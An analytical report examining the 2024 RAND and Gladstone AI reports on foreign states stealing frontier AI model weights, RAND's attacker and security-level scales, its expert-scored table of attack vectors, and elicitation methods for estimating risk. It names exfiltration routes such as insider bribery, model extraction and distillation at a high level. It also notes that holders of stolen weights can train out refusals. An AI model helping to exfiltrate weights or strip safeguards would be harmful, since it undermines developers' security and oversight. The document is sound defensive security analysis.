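# The Evidence Behind the 2024 Reports on State Theft of AI Model Weights

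## What did the 2024 reports claim, and what evidence would each claim need?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, uses many billions of them to answer a prompt. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the company that trained it. In 2024 two American reports warned that outsiders could steal the weights of the most advanced models. One, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), came from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in California. The other, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), came from Gladstone AI, a four-person company under contract to the US State Department. Both were about frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

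The two reports make narrow claims about what states can do, how well the laboratories guard themselves, what states want and what has happened so far. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. Neither RAND's report nor the executive summary of Gladstone's plan describes any theft of American AI by a foreign government.

### What a stolen copy is worth

The argument for guarding weights ahead of everything else in a laboratory is mostly about money. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computation) and, according to rumour, more than ten terabytes of text and other data. This spending produces the weights, so a thief who obtains them gets the trained model without paying to train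 it.

Weights are also easier to protect than a model's architecture or training data. The files run to terabytes, which makes a transfer easier to notice, and few people need to read them in full. The architecture, the plan of how a model's parts connect, is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many researchers need to know it. Companies often collect training data from public sources, so rivals can collect much of it too.

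To use the copy, a thief still needs the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights, and computing power for inference (running the finished model). RAND puts the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 English words. This slightly understates the thief's cost because it assumes the thief already has the machines. One terabyte of weights fills the memory of about thirteen of the leading AI chips of 2024. The expense would be minor for a state but significant for a lone hacker.

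Sella Nevo, the lead author at RAND, discussed the same issues on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024 (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). He conceded that a thief cannot always infer the whole architecture and would need some skill in machine learning, but he called these obstacles "small potatoes" beside the cost of producing the weights. He added that a company can watch how customers use its model and cut off the dangerous ones, but it cannot watch a copy on someone else's computers. He also said that whoever holds the weights can soon train out the refusals that the company trained into the model.

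Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, raised the objection that a stolen model soon goes out of date. Nevo agreed that this matters somewhat when countries are competing economically, though he thought a theft might still be worth years of progress. He thought it hardly matters if the worry is that someone will use the model to build a weapon, because a dangerous model is still dangerous after a better one appears.

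### Who wrote the reports, and for whom

RAND published its report in May 2024, after an interim version in 2023, and reissued it in June with acknowledgements and small corrections. Nevo's co-authors were Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley of RAND, and Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs. RAND's supporters funded the work through gifts. The report is about 150 pages long and draws on interviews with about thirty specialists and several hundred written sources.

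The report is more a planning manual than an investigation. RAND wanted to help the laboratories' security teams plan, and to give companies and policymakers a common vocabulary so that both sides could check a promise of "strong security". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), by a later RAND team, extends the method from weights to research know-how and explains its logic more plainly. It describes the method as a way to work out what security an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect a given asset against an adversary of a given strength. This does not require finding out whether an adversary has ever tried to steal the asset.

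Gladstone wrote its plan for a different customer, the State Department, and on a much wider subject. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose remit includes chemical, biological and nuclear risks, invited bids in October 2022 for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to its remit. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract and delivered the 247-page plan on 26 February 2024. The plan became public on 11 March. The brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who ran the company, wrote it with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that they had founded Gladstone to give the government technical advice independent of the big technology companies.

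The State Department paid for this plan but did not adopt it. The first page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not reflect those of the department or the US government. It is therefore accurate to call the plan "government-commissioned", but not to attribute its claims to the State Department with a phrase like "the State Department found". This distinction matters when people cite the plan as evidence of what American officials know.

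Model theft is also a small part of the report by Harris and colleagues, taking up one sentence of the executive summary. They worked for thirteen months and spoke with more than two hundred people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and AI laboratories. Their main concerns were weaponisation, meaning the use of AI for catastrophic attacks, and loss of control, meaning an AI system that its makers can no longer restrain. They proposed a new regulator, licences for advanced AI development, supply chain controls and a liability law. TIME reported that they also wanted Congress to outlaw training above a set amount of computing power, and the authorities to consider outlawing the open publication of powerful models' weights.

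### RAND's scales of attack and defence

Whether a laboratory is secure depends on who is attacking it, so RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which are summarized below.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
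| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; an insider has less of everything except access |
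| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, including spies and specialists in physical break-ins | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the same powers | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The figures are rough ceilings, and Nevo gave looser ones when he told Rodriguez and Harris that an OC3 operation often has dozens of people and an OC4 operation hundreds. The budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, so the phrase "a state attack", which covers both OC4 and OC5, spans a wide range. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, against targets of every kind, while OC5 is for the handful of things a government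 wants most. Whether a laboratory's weights are among them depends on the government's priorities, which a study of hacking techniques cannot determine.

The second scale describes defences, from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5. A system at SL1 should stop OC1 attackers, one at SL2 should stop OC2 attackers, and so on. Each level includes the measures of those below. SL1 is ordinary good practice such as multifactor login and access records. At SL2 the weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops, and outsiders review the defences. SL3 is the first level meant to deal with insiders. Staff may work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and the company runs a programme to spot employees who might steal. SL4 calls for four independent layers of security and for hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 calls for eight layers and a network with no connection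 to the outside world except when the model is serving customers.

RAND is less confident towards the top of this scale. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". RAND also states that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, because some of the equipment did not exist yet. The level a laboratory ought to reach depends on how dangerous its model is, and RAND leaves that judgement to others.

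### Four claims that need separate evidence

RAND's firmest claim is that states are *able* to steal weights. It writes in its summary that protecting models connected to the internet "against the most capable threat actors is currently not feasible". Later in the report, it makes the narrower claim that such a defence is not feasible with "off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles". This is easier to defend because it leaves open that a laboratory could do better with equipment nobody sells yet. Both versions rest on expert ratings of how feasible each of 38 attack vectors is. An attack vector is one type of action that brings an attacker closer to the weights. The ratings cover single steps against an average technology company, so they do not measure the chance of a complete theft from any particular laboratory. Nevo acknowledged to Rodriguez and Harris that there was "huge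 uncertainty" over the top two classes, where some experts thought standard practice would stop anyone and others thought no physically possible defence would.

Harris and colleagues are vaguer. Their summary warns that, if security is inadequate, someone could steal the most advanced AI systems from their American developers and use them as weapons against the United States. They don't say who might do this or how, and the source they cite is their own earlier survey for the same contract.

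A realistic test would provide good evidence of ability. A laboratory could hire a team with roughly the people, time and money of an OC4 operation, let it attack the real systems, and publish how far it got. Tests of this general kind, which security specialists call red-teaming, are among the eight urgent measures that RAND found the laboratories had not fully put in place. Nobody is going to stage a billion-dollar OC5 attack as an exercise, so evidence for that class has to come from intelligence agencies or from past operations against targets at least as well defended as a laboratory.

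At the top of the scale, the claim that laboratories are *poorly protected* is nearly the same as the previous claim. If SL5 is out of reach, every laboratory is exposed to OC5 attackers however careful it has been, so the exposure is not evidence of negligence. A more damaging claim would be that laboratories fall short of what they could reasonably do, at SL2 or SL3 for example. RAND makes only a mild version of this claim. It lists eight measures, including fewer people with access to the weights, fewer copies, and a programme against insider theft, and reports that they are "not yet comprehensively implemented in frontier AI organizations". That would be true whether every laboratory had done most of the list or none had started. RAND does not grade any named laboratory, and it adds that many organisations had already adopted many of the measures at the lower levels.

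The stronger language came from Gladstone's summary and from newspaper coverage of its researchers' claims. In their summary, Harris and colleagues refer to "the prospect of inadequate security" and argue that competition pushes laboratories to spend on new capabilities at the expense of safety and security. Three months later, The Washington Times (2024) reported, citing the firm's researchers, that some top laboratories had "pitiful security measures" against espionage. The word "pitiful" appears in the newspaper's own prose, not in a quotation from Gladstone. The claim was based on conversations with insiders at the laboratories.

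The claim about protection is the easiest of the four to check, at least for anyone a laboratory lets in. An auditor can compare the laboratory's defences with RAND's list. Breach reports would also help, as would a count of the people who can read the weights. Nevo illustrated why that count matters with an example in which fifty employees have full access and the company is 98 per cent sure of each one. The chance that all fifty are trustworthy is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36 per cent, which leaves nearly two chances in three of a leak. The arithmetic is sound if the employees act independently, but both figures are suppositions. A laboratory could easily replace the fifty with a real count, whereas nobody has measured the 98 per cent. The example is a good argument for restricting access, but it is not evidence that any laboratory was leaking.

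RAND has no finding on whether states intend to steal model weights, because its analysis starts by assuming they do. Most of its treatment of states "assumes an attempt by a foreign nation to surreptitiously exfiltrate model weights" (to exfiltrate is to copy data out of an organisation's systems without permission). This is a sensible way to design a defence, because defenders don't need proof that an attacker has chosen a particular target before they protect it. The feasibility scores also assume intent. Experts were to judge how willing an attacker would be to use each method when the theft required it, so nobody can cite the scores as evidence that a state wants the weights.

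The remaining argument is that somebody must be trying to steal weights because they are worth a great deal. This is plausible but weaker than it looks, because a government can get capable AI in other ways. It can pay for its own training runs, download models that their makers give away, or use distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. A government would choose theft only if it looked better than those options despite the risk of getting caught. Direct evidence of intent would be a government's orders to its spies, approaches to laboratory staff by people working for an intelligence service, or an indictment that quotes the accused's instructions on what to take. Most such evidence is secret, though some comes out in court years later. The executive summary by Harris and colleagues contains no such evidence and names no foreign government as a would-be thief.

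The remaining question is whether theft has been tried or has succeeded. RAND mentions "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking permanently. The cases are Llama, a Meta model that appeared online in 2023, and Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral that appeared in January 2024. When Rodriguez and Harris asked about them, Nevo played them down and said they were not the kind of event the report was about. Meta had been giving Llama to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to release it anyway, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer. Neither company was guarding its model closely, and no government was involved in either case as Nevo described it.

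An attempted theft and a successful one would leave different evidence. An attempt might show up in an incident report, a technical analysis that ties an intrusion to a known group, or charges against an employee. To prove a success, investigators would need records of the weights being copied out of the developer's systems, or a copy found in someone else's possession. They would also have to rule out distillation, which can produce a model that behaves very much like the original without anyone taking its weights. RAND counts distillation among its 38 attack vectors because its subject includes "mimicry" as well as theft, so anyone using that list should keep the two separate.

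The four claims are linked. For one state, one laboratory and one year, the chance of a theft is the chance that the state tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it does. The chance of success depends on the state's ability and the laboratory's protection, and nearly all of RAND's work went into estimating it. RAND took the state's intent as given. Even if an attempt would probably succeed, there will be no thefts if no state tries. A single proven theft, however, would show that at least one state wanted the weights and was able to get them, and that at least one laboratory's defences were not good enough. Neither report had such a case, so each claim has to rest on the sources below.

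| Claim | Sources used by RAND | Sources used by Harris and colleagues in their summary |
|---|---|---|
| States are able to steal weights | Expert scores; past operations against other targets; experts' accounts of operations that remain secret | The firm's own 2023 survey; conversations with officials and security experts |
| Laboratories are poorly protected | Interviews, including with laboratory staff; no published tests | The firm's own 2023 survey; conversations with laboratory staff |
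| States intend to steal weights | None: an assumption of the analysis | None; no state named |
| Theft has been tried or has succeeded | Press reports of two leaks, neither attributed to a state | None |

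## How did RAND turn expert opinion into attacker scores?

RAND's claim that states are able to steal model weights rests largely on a table of 190 scores, one for each combination of its 38 attack vectors and five classes of attacker. RAND obtained the scores by expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for estimates and combining their answers when measurements are missing. The scores' reliability depends on whom RAND asked and how it used their answers.

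### The interviews and the scoring

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight as senior security staff and six in other senior posts. Four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at a frontier laboratory. The rest were six information security specialists from the national security side of government, six prominent experts from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats (people with legitimate access who steal or help others steal). In its conclusion, RAND puts the total at 31, but the difference is too small to matter.

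Eighteen of the 32 panel members had inside knowledge of a frontier laboratory. They were qualified to judge how laboratories work, but few laboratory staff have seen an intelligence service plan an operation. The six government specialists probably knew the most about that, along with anyone else on the panel who had once done similar work. Well under 32 people may therefore have had first-hand knowledge of the top two classes of attacker.

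RAND does not link any score or statement to a person, so nobody outside RAND can tell whether the score for wiretapping, for example, came from people who had worked on wiretaps or from machine learning researchers. RAND thanks 18 experts by name, leaves out those who preferred not to be named, and warns that not everyone it consulted supports every conclusion. Serving officials and heads of security could hardly have spoken freely if RAND had attributed their answers to them.

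RAND prints its interview questions in an appendix and describes the list as informal. The interviewers varied the wording and skipped questions that did not suit a particular expert. They asked which attack methods the laboratories were underestimating, whether there were public examples of the more advanced ones, and which defences deserved priority. They also asked who else they should talk to, a recruiting method called snowball sampling. It works well in a small and secretive field, although people tend to recommend colleagues who share their views.

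RAND asked for scores in later rounds, not in the list, by having experts rate feasibility on a five-point scale. It then compiled a tentative table, showed it to the experts and invited corrections. Finally, it held workshops where experts argued over the scores in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong.

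This saved busy experts time, but an expert who left a draft score unchanged may have agreed with it or may have known nothing about the subject. RAND does not report how many experts each score is based on. Seeing a draft score also tends to bias people's answers towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. RAND did ask for fresh estimates at the start, but most experts covered only some of the rows, so many of the later comments were probably reactions to existing scores.

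RAND placed each final score at what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, rather than an arithmetic average, because some experts gave ranges or answered in words. It disregarded opinions that existing evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attackers cannot use a method that several of them have already used. This rule is sensible, but in practice it mostly pushes scores upward, because a documented attack can show that a score is too low, while it is hard to imagine a public document showing that an intelligence service is incapable of something.

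### What the experts were estimating

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60 per cent, 4 means 60 to 80 per cent and 5 means more than 80 per cent. RAND gave the experts definitions so that they would all answer the same question.

The chance is for a single operation against an average technology company with defences at SL1, the lowest of RAND's security levels. Some methods target a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, and for these the experts had to assume that the company has that defence. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if the attacker still needs other methods to get them. For example, exploiting a software flaw counts if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, but not if it only lets the attacker run code on a random company device with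 no useful permissions.

For an attack to succeed, the target must have the weakness, and the attacker must be able to exploit it and willing to accept the cost and risk. RAND combines these conditions into one score, so a low score can reflect either inability or caution. For example, an armed break-in by an OC4 attacker scores only 2. State agencies have access to armed personnel, so the low score presumably reflects the consequences of such an attack.

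RAND is inconsistent about which attacker the experts should have had in mind. It defines each score as describing the member of the class who is best at that attack, but in a note under the table it says the score describes "a single arbitrary actor" from the class. The difference matters most for OC3, which includes both large criminal groups and lone disgruntled employees. OC3 attackers score 4 for bribery, which is plausible for a rich criminal group but hardly for a lone employee. The definitions are the safer guide because the experts worked from them. Under those definitions, the scores exaggerate what a typical member of each class can do.

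### What the table contains

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) includes all 38 rows. The ten below illustrate the range. A zero-day is a software flaw known to an attacker but not to the software's maker.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws for which a fix exists but which the company has not yet fixed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
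| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Discovering a single zero-day and attacking with it | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a large stock of zero-days ready for use | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Digital access to networks with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
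| Side-channel attacks (for example, reading secrets from a machine's emissions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The scores rise steeply from amateurs to OC5, the most capable class of attacker. Amateurs score 1 on 28 of the 38 vectors and never more than 3. OC5 attackers score 5 on 20 vectors, and only two of their scores are as low as 2. OC4 attackers, the class of ordinary state operations, score 5 on only nine vectors, so the OC5 scores are a poor guide to what state hackers can usually do.

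RAND itself draws attention to the methods that only states can use. It counts eight vectors that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5, which a company that prepares only for criminals might overlook. RAND's rule is a score of 1 in the first three columns and more than 1 in at least one of the last two. Nine rows actually fit it:

- planting backdoors in the systems that control access
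- model extraction (reconstructing a model from its answers)
- side-channel attacks
- evading physical access controls
- breaking into protected hardware
- armed break-in
- military takeover
- candidate placement
- using leverage over the organisation

The count falls to eight without military takeover, which reaches 2 only at OC5. In the summary, RAND puts the number at "about a dozen", which evidently did not come from the final table. The miscount is harmless, but the nine rows are among the least certain in the table. Seven belong to categories on which, by RAND's account, the experts' answers varied widely. An eighth, model extraction, is specific to AI, and most experts agreed that the feasibility of such attacks was highly uncertain. The ninth, planting backdoors, is in a category where opinions differed little.

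RAND also set a low threshold for calling an attack feasible. Any score above 1 counts, which puts the line at a 20 per cent chance of success. RAND used this line to help decide which defences belong at which security level. Five of the nine vectors score exactly 2 for OC4, so if the experts' center of mass had been one point lower for those vectors, the rule would have moved the matching defences from SL4 to SL5. RAND also adjusted the levels in further rounds of consultation, so the rule alone did not determine them.

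All of these scores are for 2024. RAND marked seven rows as liable to change very rapidly: the five AI-specific vectors, social engineering and password cracking. It did not mark the rows on zero-days, although researchers soon began studying how much AI helps attackers find and exploit software flaws.

### Why a score of 4 is not a 70 per cent chance of theft

A score of 4 is compatible with both a single operation that will probably fail and a campaign that will probably succeed. Suppose a theft takes five steps and the attacker has a 70 per cent chance at each, the middle of the band for a score of 4. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is about 17 per cent (0.7⁵). Across ten such operations, also independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 84 per cent (1 − 0.83¹⁰).

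The width of the bands adds more uncertainty. A score of 4 covers a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success. If an operation has five steps, a 60 per cent chance at each step gives it about an 8 per cent chance overall, and an 80 per cent chance at each gives it about 33 per cent. Over ten such operations, the chance that at least one succeeds ranges from 55 to 98 per cent.

The assumption of independence is probably false. If the first operation fails because the laboratory is well defended, the next nine may fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, where all ten succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 17 per cent. Dependence between the steps usually helps the attacker, because a team that can manage the first step is more likely to manage the second. Attackers can also choose between methods. If either of two independent methods is enough for a given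 step, and each has a 70 per cent chance of working, the chance of getting past that step is 91 per cent.

None of this is in the table. RAND writes that skill at chaining attack vectors together is outside the scope of its feasibility analysis and entered the security levels only indirectly, through the experts' advice. RAND's own figures still reflect the difference between completing one step and stealing the weights. Even amateurs score 3 on three vectors (unpatched software, social engineering and exposed passwords), which means a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success against a company at SL1. Yet RAND also holds that a system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. Both can be true only if one successful step usually leaves an attacker far from reaching the weights.

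### Where the experts disagreed

RAND discloses the experts' disagreements but describes them only in words. The experts' opinions varied little on ordinary digital intrusion, such as running unauthorized code or stealing passwords. They varied widely on physical break-ins, supply chain attacks, human spies, and unusual ways of reaching data, such as wiretaps. Side-channel attacks and access to zero-days at scale were especially contentious. Across all vectors, the experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They also broadly agreed that insiders were a serious danger.

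The experts' views on defences followed the same pattern. They agreed a good deal about SL1 and SL2, and argued over details at SL3. The split that Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris came at SL4 and SL5, where some experts thought SL3 was already enough and others thought nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that a laboratory could not protect its weights unless it cut the number of people with access to the low tens, but others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Supporters said such limits would be extremely useful and barely affect normal work, while opponents said they would do harm without stopping anyone.

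The scores mostly don't reflect the experts' dispute over OC5. Every score assumes a victim at SL1, so an expert who thought SL3 was enough to stop OC5 attackers could have given the same scores as one who thought nothing would stop them. The experts disagreed about how quickly an attacker's chances fall as defences improve, which the table doesn't show. RAND's statement that nobody can currently protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers therefore depends on a further judgement, on which its experts were deeply divided.

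A single score per cell also hides how much the experts disagreed about the attack itself. If all ten experts on a panel give an attack a 3, the average is 3. The average is also 3 if five of them give it a 1 and five give it a 5, but then half think the attack is close to hopeless and half think it is close to certain to succeed. A company can plan for even odds when the panel agrees, but when the panel is split it should try to find out which half is better informed. For example, if the five who gave a 5 had seen such attacks in secret files, the average would be too low.

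The difference grows when several steps have to succeed. This example uses the middle of each band and assumes that each expert gives all five steps of a theft the same score. The united panel gives each step a 50 per cent chance, so the chance of all five succeeding is about 3 per cent. On the divided panel, the chance of all five is practically zero for experts who say 10 per cent per step and 59 per cent for those who say 90 per cent. These results average about 30 per cent, about ten times the united panel's figure, although the two panels produced the same average score.

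Experts in other fields have run into similar problems. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which covers two chemicals, notes that experts often disagree more than consensus documents suggest. Its experts also complained that the questionnaire let them state "very low confidence" but had no box for "I don't know". RAND's experts could skip a row, but the published table does not show how many did.

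### How formal methods collect and combine estimates

RAND developed Delphi, the best-known formal method of expert elicitation, in the 1950s. As Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe it in *Scalable Delphi*, experts first give estimates independently, with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the numbers and the main arguments, including those of the outliers, and the experts revise their answers. The rounds repeat until the answers settle. A study with three rounds typically takes three or four months, and large ones take far longer. A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, used several hundred experts over several years.

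RAND's procedure in 2024 resembled Delphi in its repeated rounds and its use of feedback. It differed in the workshops, where experts knew who was arguing for what. Face-to-face discussion helps people share information, but it also lets a senior or forceful person sway the others. The IDEA protocol, a newer relative of Delphi, tries to keep the benefit and avoid the harm. Its letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the steps:

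1. Each expert studies the material alone and writes down a first estimate with reasons.
2. The group discusses the points on which the estimates differ most.
3. Each expert gives a revised estimate, or repeats the old one. Nobody has to agree with anybody.
4. The organisers combine the revised estimates mathematically.

Experts who follow the full protocol give four numbers for every question: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two bounds. The organisers can then see how uncertain each expert is, as well as how much the experts' answers differ. Some groups also keep the scores anonymous in both rounds. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, this is to stop peer pressure from distorting individual judgements.

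Such a procedure would have been practical for a panel of RAND's size. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, a study of AI, national security and the enhancement of human performance, used the IDEA protocol with 33 participants. The organisers found some of them by snowball sampling, as RAND did, but kept the scores private and combined them by calculation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts, but it would be hard to find that many people who know how intelligence services break into companies and are free to discuss it.

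Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert equal weight. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, often called the Classical Model, the organisers first test the experts with "seed" questions, to which only the organisers know the answers. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, used past changes in food prices as seed questions before asking about future ones. Each expert answers with a range and receives two marks, as *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains. One is for calibration, which means that ranges given with 90% confidence should contain the true answer about 90% of the time. The other is for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. Together, the marks determine how much weight the expert's answers to the real questions receive, and an expert with very poor calibration can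 receive a weight of zero.

Cooke's method has a good record. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) summarises a comparison by Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens that covered 45 studies. Cooke's weighting did better than equal weighting in 44 of them, and better than both equal weighting and reliance on the single best expert in 27. But Cooke and Goossens judged the results with the same seed questions and scoring formula that had set the weights, which favours the method. Short tests are also unreliable. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation* cites a warning that ten seed questions are too few to show whether someone is well calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The problem is worse if the answers to the seed questions are related to one another. *Calibration scoring under dependent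 seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) offers a correction for this.

RAND could have tried seed questions for the lower classes of attacker. Security companies hired to break into their clients' systems know how often they succeed by tricking staff or exploiting an unpatched server. No comparable answers are known for OC5, the top class, at least publicly. Cooke's method would therefore have helped most where RAND's experts already agreed, and little with OC5.

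It would be unfair to fault RAND just for departing from textbook methods, because *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the ways of running an elicitation and found little empirical support for recommending one over another in almost every respect. RAND also did one thing that specialists generally recommend, which was to mix people from government, industry and the laboratories on its panel. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* describes best practice as drawing on diverse groups whose members can question each other's reasoning. RAND's omission of information about its scores is harder to excuse, because it could have printed the number of raters and the highest and lowest score for each cell without naming anyone or changing its method.

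### What later studies of AI and hacking found

Since 2024, other researchers have used formal elicitation on questions similar to RAND's. They also had problems, but they published enough for outsiders to see those problems.

In March 2025, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues reported a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with a language model's help, given the hardest exercise the model could solve in Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The starting point was 25 per cent without AI, and the experts estimated 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve even the hardest exercises.

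The range is wide partly because Murray and colleagues split the experts into two groups, which reached different conclusions from the same material. One group thought that a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other replied that real malware development is messier than any puzzle, so the model would add little. Publishing only a central estimate would have hidden this disagreement, which was the most useful finding of the exercise.

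The pilot was also small. Of twenty people invited, seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues had to discard the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Their table of individual answers shows how much a discussion can change estimates. On the easiest puzzle, one expert began at 75 per cent, while the other six listed began between 25 and 35. After the discussion, that expert came down to 30, and all seven ended between 25.5 and 30. Readers can see this shift in the table, but they cannot tell whether the discussion corrected a mistake or pressured the expert into agreeing.

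RAND's question was clearer than the pilot's, though its answers are harder to inspect. Participants in the pilot kept asking what level of defence to assume, how skilled the criminals were and how long they had. RAND had answered all of these in advance by defining the victim and setting limits on the people, time and money available to each class of attacker.

In a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to OC5 espionage, and used RAND's operational capacity scale to describe the attackers. They split each attack into steps and estimated the chance of each step given that the previous one had succeeded. Multiplying these chances gives the chance of the whole attack without assuming that the steps are independent. They also carried each expert's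 answers through the entire calculation before combining them with anyone else's, so the united panel and the divided one would still produce different results.

This method takes a lot of work, which helps explain why RAND's experts covered only some of the rows. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists and recruited nine. Each expert had to produce 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single scenario (ransomware attacks by OC3 criminals on smaller companies), then revise them after a discussion. To provide a full set of RAND's scores, each person would have had to make 190 estimates.

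Even with this care, the answers were uneven. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average also reported more uncertainty, as they arguably should. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly did. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline the organisers had supplied, apparently without taking it into account. Agreement within a group does not prove accuracy either, because, as Murray and colleagues point out, all of the experts might be far from the truth.

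Murray and colleagues used a human panel only for the OC3 scenario. For the others, including those about states, they had a language model play five different experts, and one human specialist reviewed the results for implausible values. They also modeled OC4 and OC5 attacks in broad phases instead of specific techniques, because the methods of such attackers are often unknown or highly varied. The last column of RAND's table gives OC5 attackers a separate score for each of 38 methods, which is more detail than Murray and colleagues thought the available knowledge could support.

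Lorenz and Fritz went further and replaced whole Delphi panels with language models. Nobody can observe the true chance that a given attacker will defeat a given defence, which is a problem for human panels too. Lorenz and Fritz therefore looked for tests that any reliable estimator should pass. Its estimates should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and they should move in the right direction when the evidence changes. On three sets of hacking exercises, the leading models' predictions of various AI systems' success rates correlated with the real results at 0.91 to 0.98. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and the exercises, the predictions became worthless. The panels' uncertainty estimates were less accurate, and their stated ranges contained the right answer in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases.

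RAND describes no test of either kind for its experts. Lorenz and Fritz also could not have used RAND's scores in their comparison with human panels, because they needed individual estimates, preferably with written reasons, and RAND did not publish any. In one ransomware study that did, they traced a persistent gap between the human panel and the models to an ambiguity in the question, and the gap closed when they reworded it. A similar misunderstanding among RAND's experts, which its two descriptions of the attacker could have caused, would be impossible to find now.

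### RAND's case for rough scores

RAND describes the scores as rough, the classes of attacker as points on a continuum and the whole report as a first step. It intends companies to use the table to compare their own assumptions with those of other specialists, then adjust it to their circumstances and private information. RAND does not intend the security levels it built on the table to be a formal standard.

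RAND also argues that its scores are more likely to understate the threat than overstate it. The experts presumably don't know every existing method of attack, and new ones will appear later. Many of the national security specialists told RAND that the great majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. Common ways of pricing an attack can also mislead. An analyst might value a new way to break into a web browser at $500,000 and conclude that few attackers could afford it, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little money.

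For many planning decisions this defence is good enough, because the order of the scores matters more than their exact values. Suppose a security team with a limited budget must choose whether to update its software or shield its servers against leaking signals first. According to the table, amateurs have roughly even odds of exploiting unpatched software, while only states have much chance of succeeding with side-channel attacks. The team would therefore update its software first, even if either score changed by a point.

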